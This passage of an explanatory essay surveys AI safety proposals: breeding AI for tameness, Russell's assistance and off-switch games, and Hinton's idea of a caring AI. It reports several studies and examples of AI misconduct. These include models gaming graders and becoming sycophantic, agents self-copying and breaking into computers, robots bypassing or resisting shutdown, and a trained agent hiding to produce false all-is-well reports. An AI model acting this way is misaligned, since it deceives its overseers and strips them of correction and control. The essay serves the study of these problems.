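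These are reasonable expectations for feral programs of roughly today's ability. Boudry mentions in a footnote the exception that our ancestors drove several large species to extinction because they were so much more intelligent than their prey, but answers that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as humans. Domestication therefore protects people from feral AI only if it has already produced loyal systems that are just as capable.

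The exchange continued in the same journal in July. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers can judge increasingly complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss a rare, catastrophic failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and "not without risk", but notes that breeders selected dogs by outward traits for thousands of years without understanding the mechanisms behind them. Those breeders could recover from misjudging a dog and try again with another, which may not be possible after a catastrophic AI failure.

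Researchers also disagree about how close AI is to going feral. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers and installed copies there. They say this is not yet evolution, but that it makes evolution possible. Boudry looks instead at the methods developers use. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, coding agents rewrite themselves over many generations, but humans chose the programming tests that determine which agents have descendants.

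The two sides hold similar positions on policy. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues want humans to keep "absolute and complete" central control over all reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators could not enforce such a rule without measurable criteria for when a system has become capable of evolving. Control over downloadable models is already far from complete, and nobody has proposed a way to regain it.

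### Training as a kind of breeding

Most of this argument concerns selection between finished systems, but much of an AI system's character forms during training, which only partly resembles breeding. Boudry cites the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that selection in machine learning acts on parameters and training procedures, while whole systems do not struggle to survive. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (a person or another program) scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of behavior become more common.

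A small advantage is enough for a behaviour to take over. If a tendency appears in a share *p* of attempts, and each round of training multiplies its odds by *w*, the share after the next round is

*pw* / (1 − *p* + *pw*)

Suppose a model pleases its grader at the user's expense in 1% of attempts, and this scores slightly better than honest help, so *w* is 1.05. The model will do this in half of its attempts after about 94 rounds and in 99% after about 188, although no developer wanted it to.

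Christiano was describing this kind of selection when he warned in Toronto that models are learning to game the grading. Dog breeders have had the same problem: by selecting for the approval of show judges, they produced flat-faced dogs that struggle to breathe. Belyaev mostly avoided it, because a fox that is friendly whenever a person reaches into its cage is, for practical purposes, tame. Developers who want an honest assistant have no test as direct as this. They can reward answers that a grader considers honest, and Boudry concedes that the pressure to be helpful and obedient has already made AI systems "sycophantic", an unintended trait like the foxes' white patches.

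Training a model on many different tasks could make this worse. Suppose developers run a thousand rounds of training. If they use them all on one task, a trick that works only on that task gets as much reinforcement as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If they spread the rounds over a hundred tasks, each trick gets ten rounds of reinforcement, while the general habit still gets a thousand.

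If real training works in roughly this way, that is a problem for anyone who hopes to breed AI for tameness, because developers use varied training to make models generally useful. A bad outcome is not inevitable, since honesty also works across environments and would spread in the same way if graders reliably rewarded it. Success would then depend on how hard the graders were to fool, and a more capable model would presumably be better at fooling them.

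### Where the comparison breaks down

People have always been smarter than the animals they domesticated. Domestication doesn't require intelligence, since leafcutter ants domesticated a fungus, but the fungus cannot plan against the ants. A farmer who loses control of a bull can still turn to fences, guns and neighbours, and remains smarter than the bull. Controllers who bred an AI more capable than themselves could rely only on its tameness, so they would need to finish taming it before it overtook them. The sparrows in Bostrom's fable get this order wrong when they go looking for an owl before anyone knows how to tame one.

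AI generations can also be far shorter than those of foxes, which breed once a year. Trut's group needed 40 years to breed 30 to 35 generations. Boudry is somewhat reassured that blind selection would need a great many generations, perhaps millions, to produce a drive for self-preservation. If a feral program copied itself once an hour, a million generations would take 114 years, but at one copy a minute they would take less than two. Fewer generations might be enough, because AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve their own design, which foxes cannot do. As long as people control the copying, this speed helps them. They can test a model on thousands of situations in a day and replace it within months, whereas Belyaev had to wait a year for the next litter.

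The foxes did not know that the hand in their cage was a test that decided whether they would breed. An AI system trained on human writing, however, can learn how developers select models, and if it had aims of its own, it would have a reason to act tame. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular as an explanation of where selfishness comes from, because a system must already be selfish before it hides its selfishness to survive. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but selection is only one possible source of bad aims. Instrumental convergence is another, and training that rewards pleasing the grader may be a third. A system that understood the selection process could prevent it from removing those aims, whatever their source, and Boudry and Friederich say that their argument does not rule out a catastrophe of this kind.

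Boudry doubts that language models have aims to hide. When a model deceives someone in a test, Boudry thinks it is continuing a story in which deception fits, much as it would profess love in a romance. On this view, a deployed model's future doesn't depend on whether the lie succeeds, and the model will wait forever if nobody gives it a task. This may well describe a chatbot, but it fits less well with an agent that pursues one task for days. Boudry also allows that a mere imitation of a deceptive human "can be worrying enough".

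Domestication also has to continue with every generation. People have kept dogs tame by continuing to choose which ones breed, and every AI developer would need to take the same care with each new generation of systems. The yearly risk would have to fall towards zero even as the systems became more capable. Later breeders can deal with the bad dogs that result from a lapse in breeding, but Boudry himself expects that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate. Breeding for tameness can reduce the danger from AI that people can still overpower. To keep working after that, it would have to produce systems that stayed tame without a breeder.

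### Humans as the domesticated species

Boudry and Friederich recall that in 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and that people would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith suggested that humans may end up as AI's pets rather than its masters. Boudry disputes this argument.

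People have questioned whether humans were in charge of domestication. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* quotes the archaeologist David Rindos, who wrote that one might equally well say "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them". Müller and colleagues ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be stronger. Boudry considers such talk misleading, since people simply grew what they liked. By Purugganan's definition, humans were fairly clearly in charge, because wheat has never controlled which humans have children. Purugganan also doubts that humans are a domesticated species, since no other species has controlled their fitness.

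To domesticate people, an AI would have to control which of them survived or had children, and gain something from them as a result; making itself indispensable would not be enough. It might do this without force, by influencing whom people met, where they lived and whether they could afford a family.

Domestication has been a success for animals if success is measured only by their numbers. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals on Earth, according to Boudry and Friederich. But the number of domesticated animals depends on their usefulness. Working horses became far rarer once engines could do their work more cheaply, and a superintelligence might need no work from humans. Pets do not have to be useful, but they need an owner who cares about them. Whether training could make an AI care about people is a separate problem.

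Becoming pets would at least let humans coexist with a more capable AI, for as long as the AI wanted them to. The AI would also decide which humans had children, and might select for contentment as strictly as Belyaev selected for tameness. Over the years, several of the tame foxes escaped from the farm and stayed away for days. All of them came back, and Trut thinks they probably could not have survived in the wild.

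The foxes were not safe at the institute either. For years it covered most of its costs by selling the pelts of animals it had culled from the herd. The herd numbered 700 in 1996. Two years later, when most of the foxes belonged to the elite class that sought out human company, the institute ran out of money for food and salaries and cut the herd to 100.

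## Russell's proposal: a machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell wants a machine that accepts correction because it has worked out that it should, rather than because of a temperament that has to be selected for in every generation, as in tame foxes. In *Human Compatible*, he traces the danger of advanced AI to what he calls the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it looks for the best way to achieve it. This works for a laboratory robot that can do little except drive to the lift and greet visitors, since its designers can foresee most of what might happen. With a powerful machine in the outside world, people would be like King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food and family.

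Russell offers developers three principles instead:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Preferences here cover everything a person might care about, no matter how far in the future, and behaviour covers any choice between options. The machine must give every logically possible set of preferences some probability, however small. Much of the later argument depends on whether anyone could build such a machine.

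Russell was still making the case in October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped its planned GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed the model was deceptive. "I think it's about time," he said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian report of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he regrets using the term "alignment" in 2014. He said people think the answer is to build machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He proposes machines that behave well without knowing exactly what we want.

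### The assistance game

Russell and three co-authors had already put the idea into mathematical form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016). The paper describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward function. The function depends on a parameter *θ*, which stands for what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, while the robot knows only how probable each value is. The robot can do well only by serving the human, so it has to learn *θ* from what the human does. It doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for them, without coming to want any itself.

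The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, they would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed it was watching someone work alone would infer a clear preference for paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, they lose 0.04 on their own work, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The most efficient way to do a task can therefore be a poor way to show the robot what the person wants, and a robot that expects people to teach will understand them better than one that only watches.

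### The off switch

The same four researchers applied this to correction in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. The human knows *U* and the robot does not. The robot has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. This is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
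- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0.

A rational human lets the action go ahead only if *U* is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E stands for the average over everything the robot thinks possible. Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* and never less than 0,

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

and deferring is never worse than the better of the other two choices. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

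Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers, the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad, so deferring is worth +6 on average. The robot gains because it learns from the human's decision whether the action is good.

This improves on the standard model because nobody has to program the robot to value its off switch. But it works only if the human's decision depends on *U*. If the switch went off at random, deferring would give the robot no information, and it could do at least as well by deciding for itself.

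### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

The same numbers show how this happens by degrees. Let the human now make the wrong decision one time in ten, whichever decision is right:

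| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a human who errs one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

If the robot is 60% or 90% sure the action is good, it should still defer to the fallible human. At 99% it should not, because the human would wrongly stop a good action far more often than they would rightly stop a bad one. The threshold is just under 95%. A robot that starts at 60% can pass it after two approvals if the same action comes up repeatedly and the human's errors are independent. The first approval makes the robot 93% sure, so it asks again next time, and the second makes it 99% sure, so it stops asking.

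The machine defers less as its confidence in its own answers outgrows its controllers' reliability. Anyone would want this when the question is about coffee. But a superintelligence is the extreme case, because it would become sure of its answers to a great many questions, and its controllers might be wrong about the hardest ones far more often than one time in ten.

Human errors need not be so evenly spread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, and a robot whose estimate of *U* follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the best alternative is then

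Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′] − |*μ*| Pr(*C*)

Here *π*′ measures how much the human's chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and Pr(*C*) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of what the robot might learn, and the second is the cost of interference. As the robot learns, *σ*² shrinks towards zero and so does the first term, but the second remains as long as the human might wrongly overrule the robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

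A robot is more likely to defer to people when the stakes are high. If the bad outcome in the first example were worth −1,000,000 instead of −20, the robot would not bypass the fallible human until it put the chance of that outcome below about one in 900,000. A machine that considered extinction as bad as people do would therefore be extremely reluctant to risk it without permission, provided it recognised the risk.

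Designers could also try to keep the machine less sure of what people want than the evidence warrants. This strengthens its reason to defer but makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose between, so a company with competitors would be under pressure to let its machine learn.

### When the machine's model is wrong

Fading deference might not matter if the machine were right about what people want. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) shows that a robot with a perfect model of human preferences can always do better for people than one that obeys blindly. Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that people want an off switch mainly for when the machine's model is wrong.

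Carey's example is a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. One time in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, so the machine scores the −50 outcome as +54. The faulty machine still learns from the human whether the risky action is worth 2 or −50, but it takes that action whatever the human orders, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. This leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of games and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other games can add to it. Adding an off switch does not help, since the faulty machine has no reason to obey it either.

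Forcing the machine to obey the switch raises the average result to +0.9. But if the machine can reach the risky action by a route where the switch does not work, it takes that route. When Carey tries rewarding it for shutting down, it also shuts down when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly equals what it would have received by carrying on, its choice depends on trivial considerations, such as whether it could find a use for the parts of the switch. Carey concludes that designers need a system that obeys shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, verified module is correct, but leaves open how to build it.

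*Should Robots be Obedient?* offers a partial reply. A robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something people care about and too much if the model includes irrelevant things, so designers should prefer a model that includes too much. A robot with a good model should nearly always follow a person's first order. If it would disobey that order, this is a sign that its model is missing something, and it can become more obedient. Carey answers that a system built to notice some kinds of mistake will still be impossible to correct when it makes others.

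A machine can be impossible to correct even when its list of possible goals is complete. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a robot helping a person build one of two shapes from blocks. The next step for the first shape is a block at the side. The second shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 25%. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot raises its estimate to 40%, still rates the second shape as more likely, and completes that one. If the person puts a block on top, the robot also completes the second shape, so the person has no way to stop it.

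The robot can fix this by assuming that people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have shown it by starting at the top, so a block at the side now clearly indicates the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough for a class of games that requires every goal to have some action that can signal it. The general case is still too hard to compute.

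*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the more basic objection that an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function, and leaves the machine uncertain only about which one. People often want incompatible things, and what they want changes from day to day. Someone therefore has to choose the rule the machine uses to infer preferences from behaviour, and a mistake in that rule is harder for the machine to detect than a mistake about any one preference.

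### When the machine has nothing left to ask

Researchers at MIRI make a related objection that they call the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that has learned only a fragment of human values. The machine aims to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, but is not yet sure what that colour is. People who reach for the off switch can argue that it should yield because they know the colour and it does not, but the machine would do better by its own goal if it resisted, found out the colour, and then made the paperclips. More generally, a machine that can foresee when it will finish learning has a reason to resist from the start.

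Russell replied that the machine in the example has ruled out everything except paperclips, which his second principle forbids. A machine with a broad enough prior (its probabilities before it has seen any evidence) would act cautiously and ask permission for as long as it could learn more. It might keep observing without permission, but only where this was certain to be harmless. He thought people would probably still do far better than they could unaided if the machine's final idea of their preferences was close enough to the truth to get them 99.9% of what they could have had.

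Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain what people want. He expects that a machine using any learning rule people now know how to write would settle on values far from real human ones. Nobody would need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, but if the designers had left out one line, the machine would not let them add it later.

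Russell and Yudkowsky both accept that a machine with a fixed and mistaken idea of human preferences would resist being switched off, but they disagree about how likely designers are to build one. Carey points out that Russell's broad prior would require reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values, which is intractable. Real designers would have to use shortcuts, and each shortcut might exclude the truth. Russell's argument is stronger for an ideal machine, but Yudkowsky's is stronger for the machines people are likely to build. An observer would also be unable to tell whether a machine was resisting because it understood people better than they understand themselves or because it had misunderstood them.

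Russell helped to show that even an ideal machine may act without asking people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops the original game's assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. In one example, an AI has code to delete files for a user. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which of the two the code was written for. Matching code scores +3 on the old system and +5 on the new one. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly and scores −1, but new code on the old system crashes the computer and scores −5. If the AI always asks, the user does best to say yes on the new system and no on the old, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75.

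Both players here are perfectly rational and want the same thing, yet the best policy sometimes bypasses the human. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that observes everything the human observes never needs to defer. They also found that the obvious fixes, giving the human more information or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages, sometimes make the AI defer less. People would still have one advantage over a superintelligence, their knowledge of what they want, but Russell's machine is designed to learn that too.

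This kind of deference therefore protects people best early on, while the machine still has much to learn and people can still judge its plans. It would last longer if people's preferences kept changing in ways the machine could not predict. Otherwise, permanent protection would depend on what the machine had learned before it stopped deferring, and people could not count on correcting it after that.

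### What developers have built

For years researchers could solve assistance games only with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), another paper Russell co-wrote, solved one with more than 10^400. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft without seeing the plan. A standard training method failed because the assistant was penalized so often for wrong guesses that it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the goal and the player's next moves, and had the assistant use those predictions to search ahead, much as chess programs do.

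With a simulated player, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant broke other wrong ones itself. This is good evidence that a machine can learn from correction on a task with a vast number of possible goals, but much weaker evidence about shutdown, since a Minecraft assistant has no off switch to disable and knows no more about houses than the player does. In an early experiment, the team rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, and noted that this could be dangerous because the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

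Leading AI companies do not train their general assistants this way. Laidlaw and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training on people's ratings that Christiano helped to develop, as part of the dominant approach. This training rewards a good single reply, which discourages clarifying questions, and it rewards fooling the rater. As future work, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest an alternative in which one language model plays a user with a hidden task and another judges from the whole conversation whether the assistant completed it.

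The closest current research trains assistants with simulated users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) still describes training on single replies as widely adopted, and finds that training with simulated users consistently matches or beats it only if those users behave enough like real people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), Ellis, Myers and colleagues train a coding assistant to increase what its user can achieve without inferring the user's goals, which includes leaving important decisions to the user. In a study, 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions.

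Much recent work on shutdown looks for deference that does not fade as the machine learns. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that already tries to serve human preferences, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts changes to it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes accepting shutdown a separate objective and proves that this works in an adapted off-switch game. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. Such an agent would not need to be unsure of its objective, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for combining Russell's uncertainty with gaps in the machine's preferences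 like those Thornley proposes.

Unfinished tasks lead some top models to resist shutdown, according to a finding by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), which offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances. It also sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe. When current models do comply, this is more likely because developers trained them to than because the models are unsure what people want. *The Veto Variable* considers it plausible that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make a model stably accept correction, which would not require Russell's uncertainty.

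## Hinton's proposal: an AI that cares for people as a mother for her baby

Russell's machine defers to people as long as it has something to learn from them. Geoffrey Hinton is concerned with the time after that, when AI is far more intelligent than people and has no need to defer. He thinks nobody could keep such a system submissive, so people will be safe only if it cares about them.

### What Hinton proposes

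Hinton presented the idea in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He argued that any smart AI agent will soon acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He concluded, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me."

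Later that year, he explained the idea at more length in a TMTPost interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He said technology executives imagine superintelligence as a brilliant assistant that does the work while they take the credit, and he wants them to think of themselves as babies instead. Because of evolution, a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she "genuinely cares". Under Hinton's proposal, developers would do for AI what evolution did for mothers, building an AI that cares more about people than about itself. The AI would be able to rewrite its own code and stop caring, but it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off because they know it would be bad for the baby.

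*Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides the alignment problem into two claims, that superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity and that they might be motivated to do so. Hinton accepts that they will be able to and wants to remove the motive. He dismisses kill switches because a system more persuasive than people could talk the person in charge out of using one.

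Hinton is tentative about the proposal. At Ai4 he said he did not know how to achieve it technically, according to Entrepreneur. In a 2026 talk in Toronto he called it "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. At a festival in Tenerife in October 2026, he told an interviewer that if developers don't make AI care about people, "we're toast". But he also questioned there whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last once it could change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*. The proposal would provide permanent protection only if that disposition lasted.

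### Does the baby control the mother?

A baby can get its mother to meet a few needs by crying, but it can't decide things like where the family lives. Crying works only because mothers already respond to it. Natural selection produced that response over a vast number of generations in which the young of indifferent mothers tended to die. In Hinton's analogy, people are in evolution's position while they build the AI and in the baby's position once it is running. Nearly all their control comes from how they build it, so being in the baby's position gives them no extra way to correct an AI that was built badly.

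The baby is not the only example of a weaker party controlling a stronger one. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, yet it makes an infected ant climb a plant and bite into it, then grows out of the ant's body. The mother and the ant cannot redesign the mechanisms in themselves that the baby and the fungus act through, but a superintelligence might be able to redesign its own.

Biologists explain a mother's sacrifices by the genes she shares with her young. According to a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964, natural selection favours helping another animal when

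*rB* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit to the recipient, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child, *r* is one half, so selection favours care that costs her less than half of what the child gains. For an AI and a human, *r* is zero, and no benefit to the human would be large enough. This might seem to rule out a motherly AI, but the rule describes only what natural selection favours. Breeders have produced cows that give far more milk than a calf could drink, and developers too can build things that natural selection would not. The rule becomes relevant if AI systems go feral, because selection would then do nothing to maintain their care for people and might remove it as a waste of resources.

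### Do parents always protect?

Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that maternal instinct may not exist in the form Hinton assumes. Many women feel no immediate connection with their baby, and research continues to find that mothers often learn the bond over time. Similarly, the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt reported in 1967 that female rats that had never been pregnant began to look after pups after about a week with them. These findings weaken Hinton's picture of care as built in, but they make his proposal slightly more plausible, since an AI system has no hormones but can learn.

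Animal parents also abandon their young. A giant panda that has twins in the wild usually raises only one. The biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974 that a young animal gains by demanding more care than it is in its parent's interest to give, because the parent can have other offspring. Mammal mothers eventually refuse to nurse, and many drive their young away. Natural selection favours parents that leave many descendants, and protecting a particular child only sometimes helps them do that.

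A motherly AI would have to care for about eight billion people who want incompatible things. Hinton raises this objection to other people's plans for alignment, and told TMTPost that asking AI to align with human values is like asking someone to draw a line parallel to two lines at right angles. His own proposal doesn't require people to agree, because a mother can settle a fight between her children without taking either side. But she settles it by deciding what is good for them, and the AI would have to do the same for humanity.

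### Would people be free?

Hinton has said that people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". Boran (2026) argues in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* that this rests on sexist assumptions, since it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. Hinton could address that objection by saying "parent" instead of "mother". Boran also reports an objection from Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher and friend of Hinton's, who wants AI that preserves "human dignity" and "human agency". Li's objection would apply even if the proposal worked as intended.

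Good parents want their children to become independent. BetaKit reported that one of Hinton's slides in Toronto said the AI should want people "to be happy and to realize their full but rather limited potential". An AI that took this seriously might let adults run their own lives and make mistakes, but it would decide which mistakes were too dangerous to allow. Children eventually catch up with their parents and can overrule them, whereas people would never catch up with a superintelligence that kept improving. An AI that cared for people would also not always obey them. The toddler alone in a self-driving car, from the work on Russell's off switch, should not have a working off switch, and a loving parent would disconnect it.

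### The example of cats

Cats may be a better model than babies because they get food, shelter and medical care from a far more intelligent species that is not closely related to them. Part of their success seems to come from using the same methods as babies. In 2009 Karen McComb and colleagues at the University of Sussex compared the purrs of cats asking for food with their other purrs. The food purrs contained a high-pitched component resembling a baby's cry, and people, including those with no experience of cats, found them more urgent and less pleasant.

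This shows that care can extend to another species without any genetic advantage. People were already inclined to look after small, helpless creatures, and cats benefited from this even though they did not design people and do not understand them. Human writing may give AI developers a similar starting point, since it contains a great deal about looking after the weak.

The cats' position is less attractive in other ways. Owners have most of them neutered and decide whether they may go outside and when a vet should put them down. Cats are also one of the few species that people have grown fond of, so they are an unusually favorable example of how humans treat other animals.

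A disposition that responds to a signal can also benefit the wrong party. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest. Nick Davies and colleagues found in 1998 that the chick's rapid begging call sounds like a whole brood of warblers. An AI that learned to promote the signs of human happiness might similarly come to prefer something that produced those signs using fewer resources than people do.

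### Would the AI keep caring?

Hinton argues that a caring AI would not want to stop caring. This is a good argument for an AI that plans ahead, because instrumental convergence gives it a reason to protect its aims. It would refuse to stop caring even if its future self would be content not to care. A better planner would also be better at protecting its aims from accidents, so the yearly risk that the AI stops caring could fall as it became more capable, unlike the risk that it escapes from a box.

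The argument depends on what the AI cares about. A mother bothered only by the noise of crying could buy earplugs and lose nothing that mattered to her, but one who cared about the baby would want to hear it when it cried. Hinton mentions both the unbearable noise and the care, but only the care gives a mother a reason to keep her instincts. Developers who penalise an AI for signs of human distress might produce one that cares only about avoiding those signs, and not about the people.

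Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested something close to this. Balogh argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and had a "mother" network teach a "child" network to look after people in a tiny simulated world. When someone asks for water, the child has two steps to bring it, but the water may be poisoned, and the child can earn rewards from its own task instead of helping. After training, Balogh gave the child a new action, hiding, which always produced a report that all was well. A child that learned what was acceptable from these reports hid at almost every step, though someone was waiting for water about half the time. It did 22 times the unavoidable level of harm, while the reported harm was zero. A child that judged by what actually happened to the person did only unavoidable harm.

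Balogh also examined what it would take for an AI to put people first, as Hinton wants. Making harmful actions less attractive may not be enough. Suppose care multiplies the value of any harmful action by 0.1, and helping a thirsty person is worth 3. Neglecting the person for a task worth 20 counts as 2, so the AI helps. If the task is worth 60, neglect counts as 6, and the AI leaves the person thirsty. A smaller multiplier only raises the task value at which this happens. Balogh instead used a veto, which removes unacceptable actions before the AI compares rewards. If every action does some harm, the AI must choose among the least harmful.

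The veto must account for delayed harm. If the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the child can spend one on its own task without causing immediate harm, but it then has too little time to replace the water and deliver it. In an early test, one run in five kept neglecting people in this way. After Balogh included future consequences in the training, the networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes, even after further learning had changed their internal representations.

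These results are encouraging about learning but don't resolve Hinton's doubt. Balogh protected the veto and the network's update rule from interference, and has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep them. Balogh also gave the child stronger temptations but not greater intelligence. The child has only 27 kinds of situation to judge, and the guarantee already fails if two people can ask for water at once. The mechanism also preserves a wrong set of judgements as reliably as a right one.

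An AI that wanted to keep caring for people could still lose that care by accident when it built a successor. A careful AI would check its successors and might reduce the error rate quickly enough to keep the total risk bounded. An AI could also come to understand people's welfare differently as it learned more, and believe that it was still being faithful to its original aim. At Ai4, Hinton said only that "most" AI mothers would want to keep their instincts. He expects them to restrain the others, which would make them guardian AIs.

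### Can developers train an AI to care?

Hinton doesn't think today's systems have this kind of care. In September 2026 he said their "main concern is not our well-being" but achieving whatever goal people give them, as Ma reports. When asked in November 2025 whether work on his proposal had begun, he replied "Not really", according to Balogh.

The general idea is older than Hinton's proposal. *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines* (2024) proposes making kindness a basic motivation of AI, but notes that an AI would first need a working understanding of other minds. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers giving AI the innate drives behind human morality, on the grounds that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI probably can too. But what code would give an AI those drives remains "an unsolved problem".

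In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied how to train good conduct in general, rather than parental care, using older Claude models. They measured misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar cases improved its test score but not its results on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

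This is good evidence that a model can apply what it learns about right and wrong in one situation to another. It is weaker evidence that the model cares for people. A model might learn what a good character would do in a written dilemma and act accordingly, but stop doing so when it had real power and a strong reason to act otherwise.

In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of the company's models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues may have found some methods that generalize well, but developers would need to know that a method does so before relying on it with a superintelligence.

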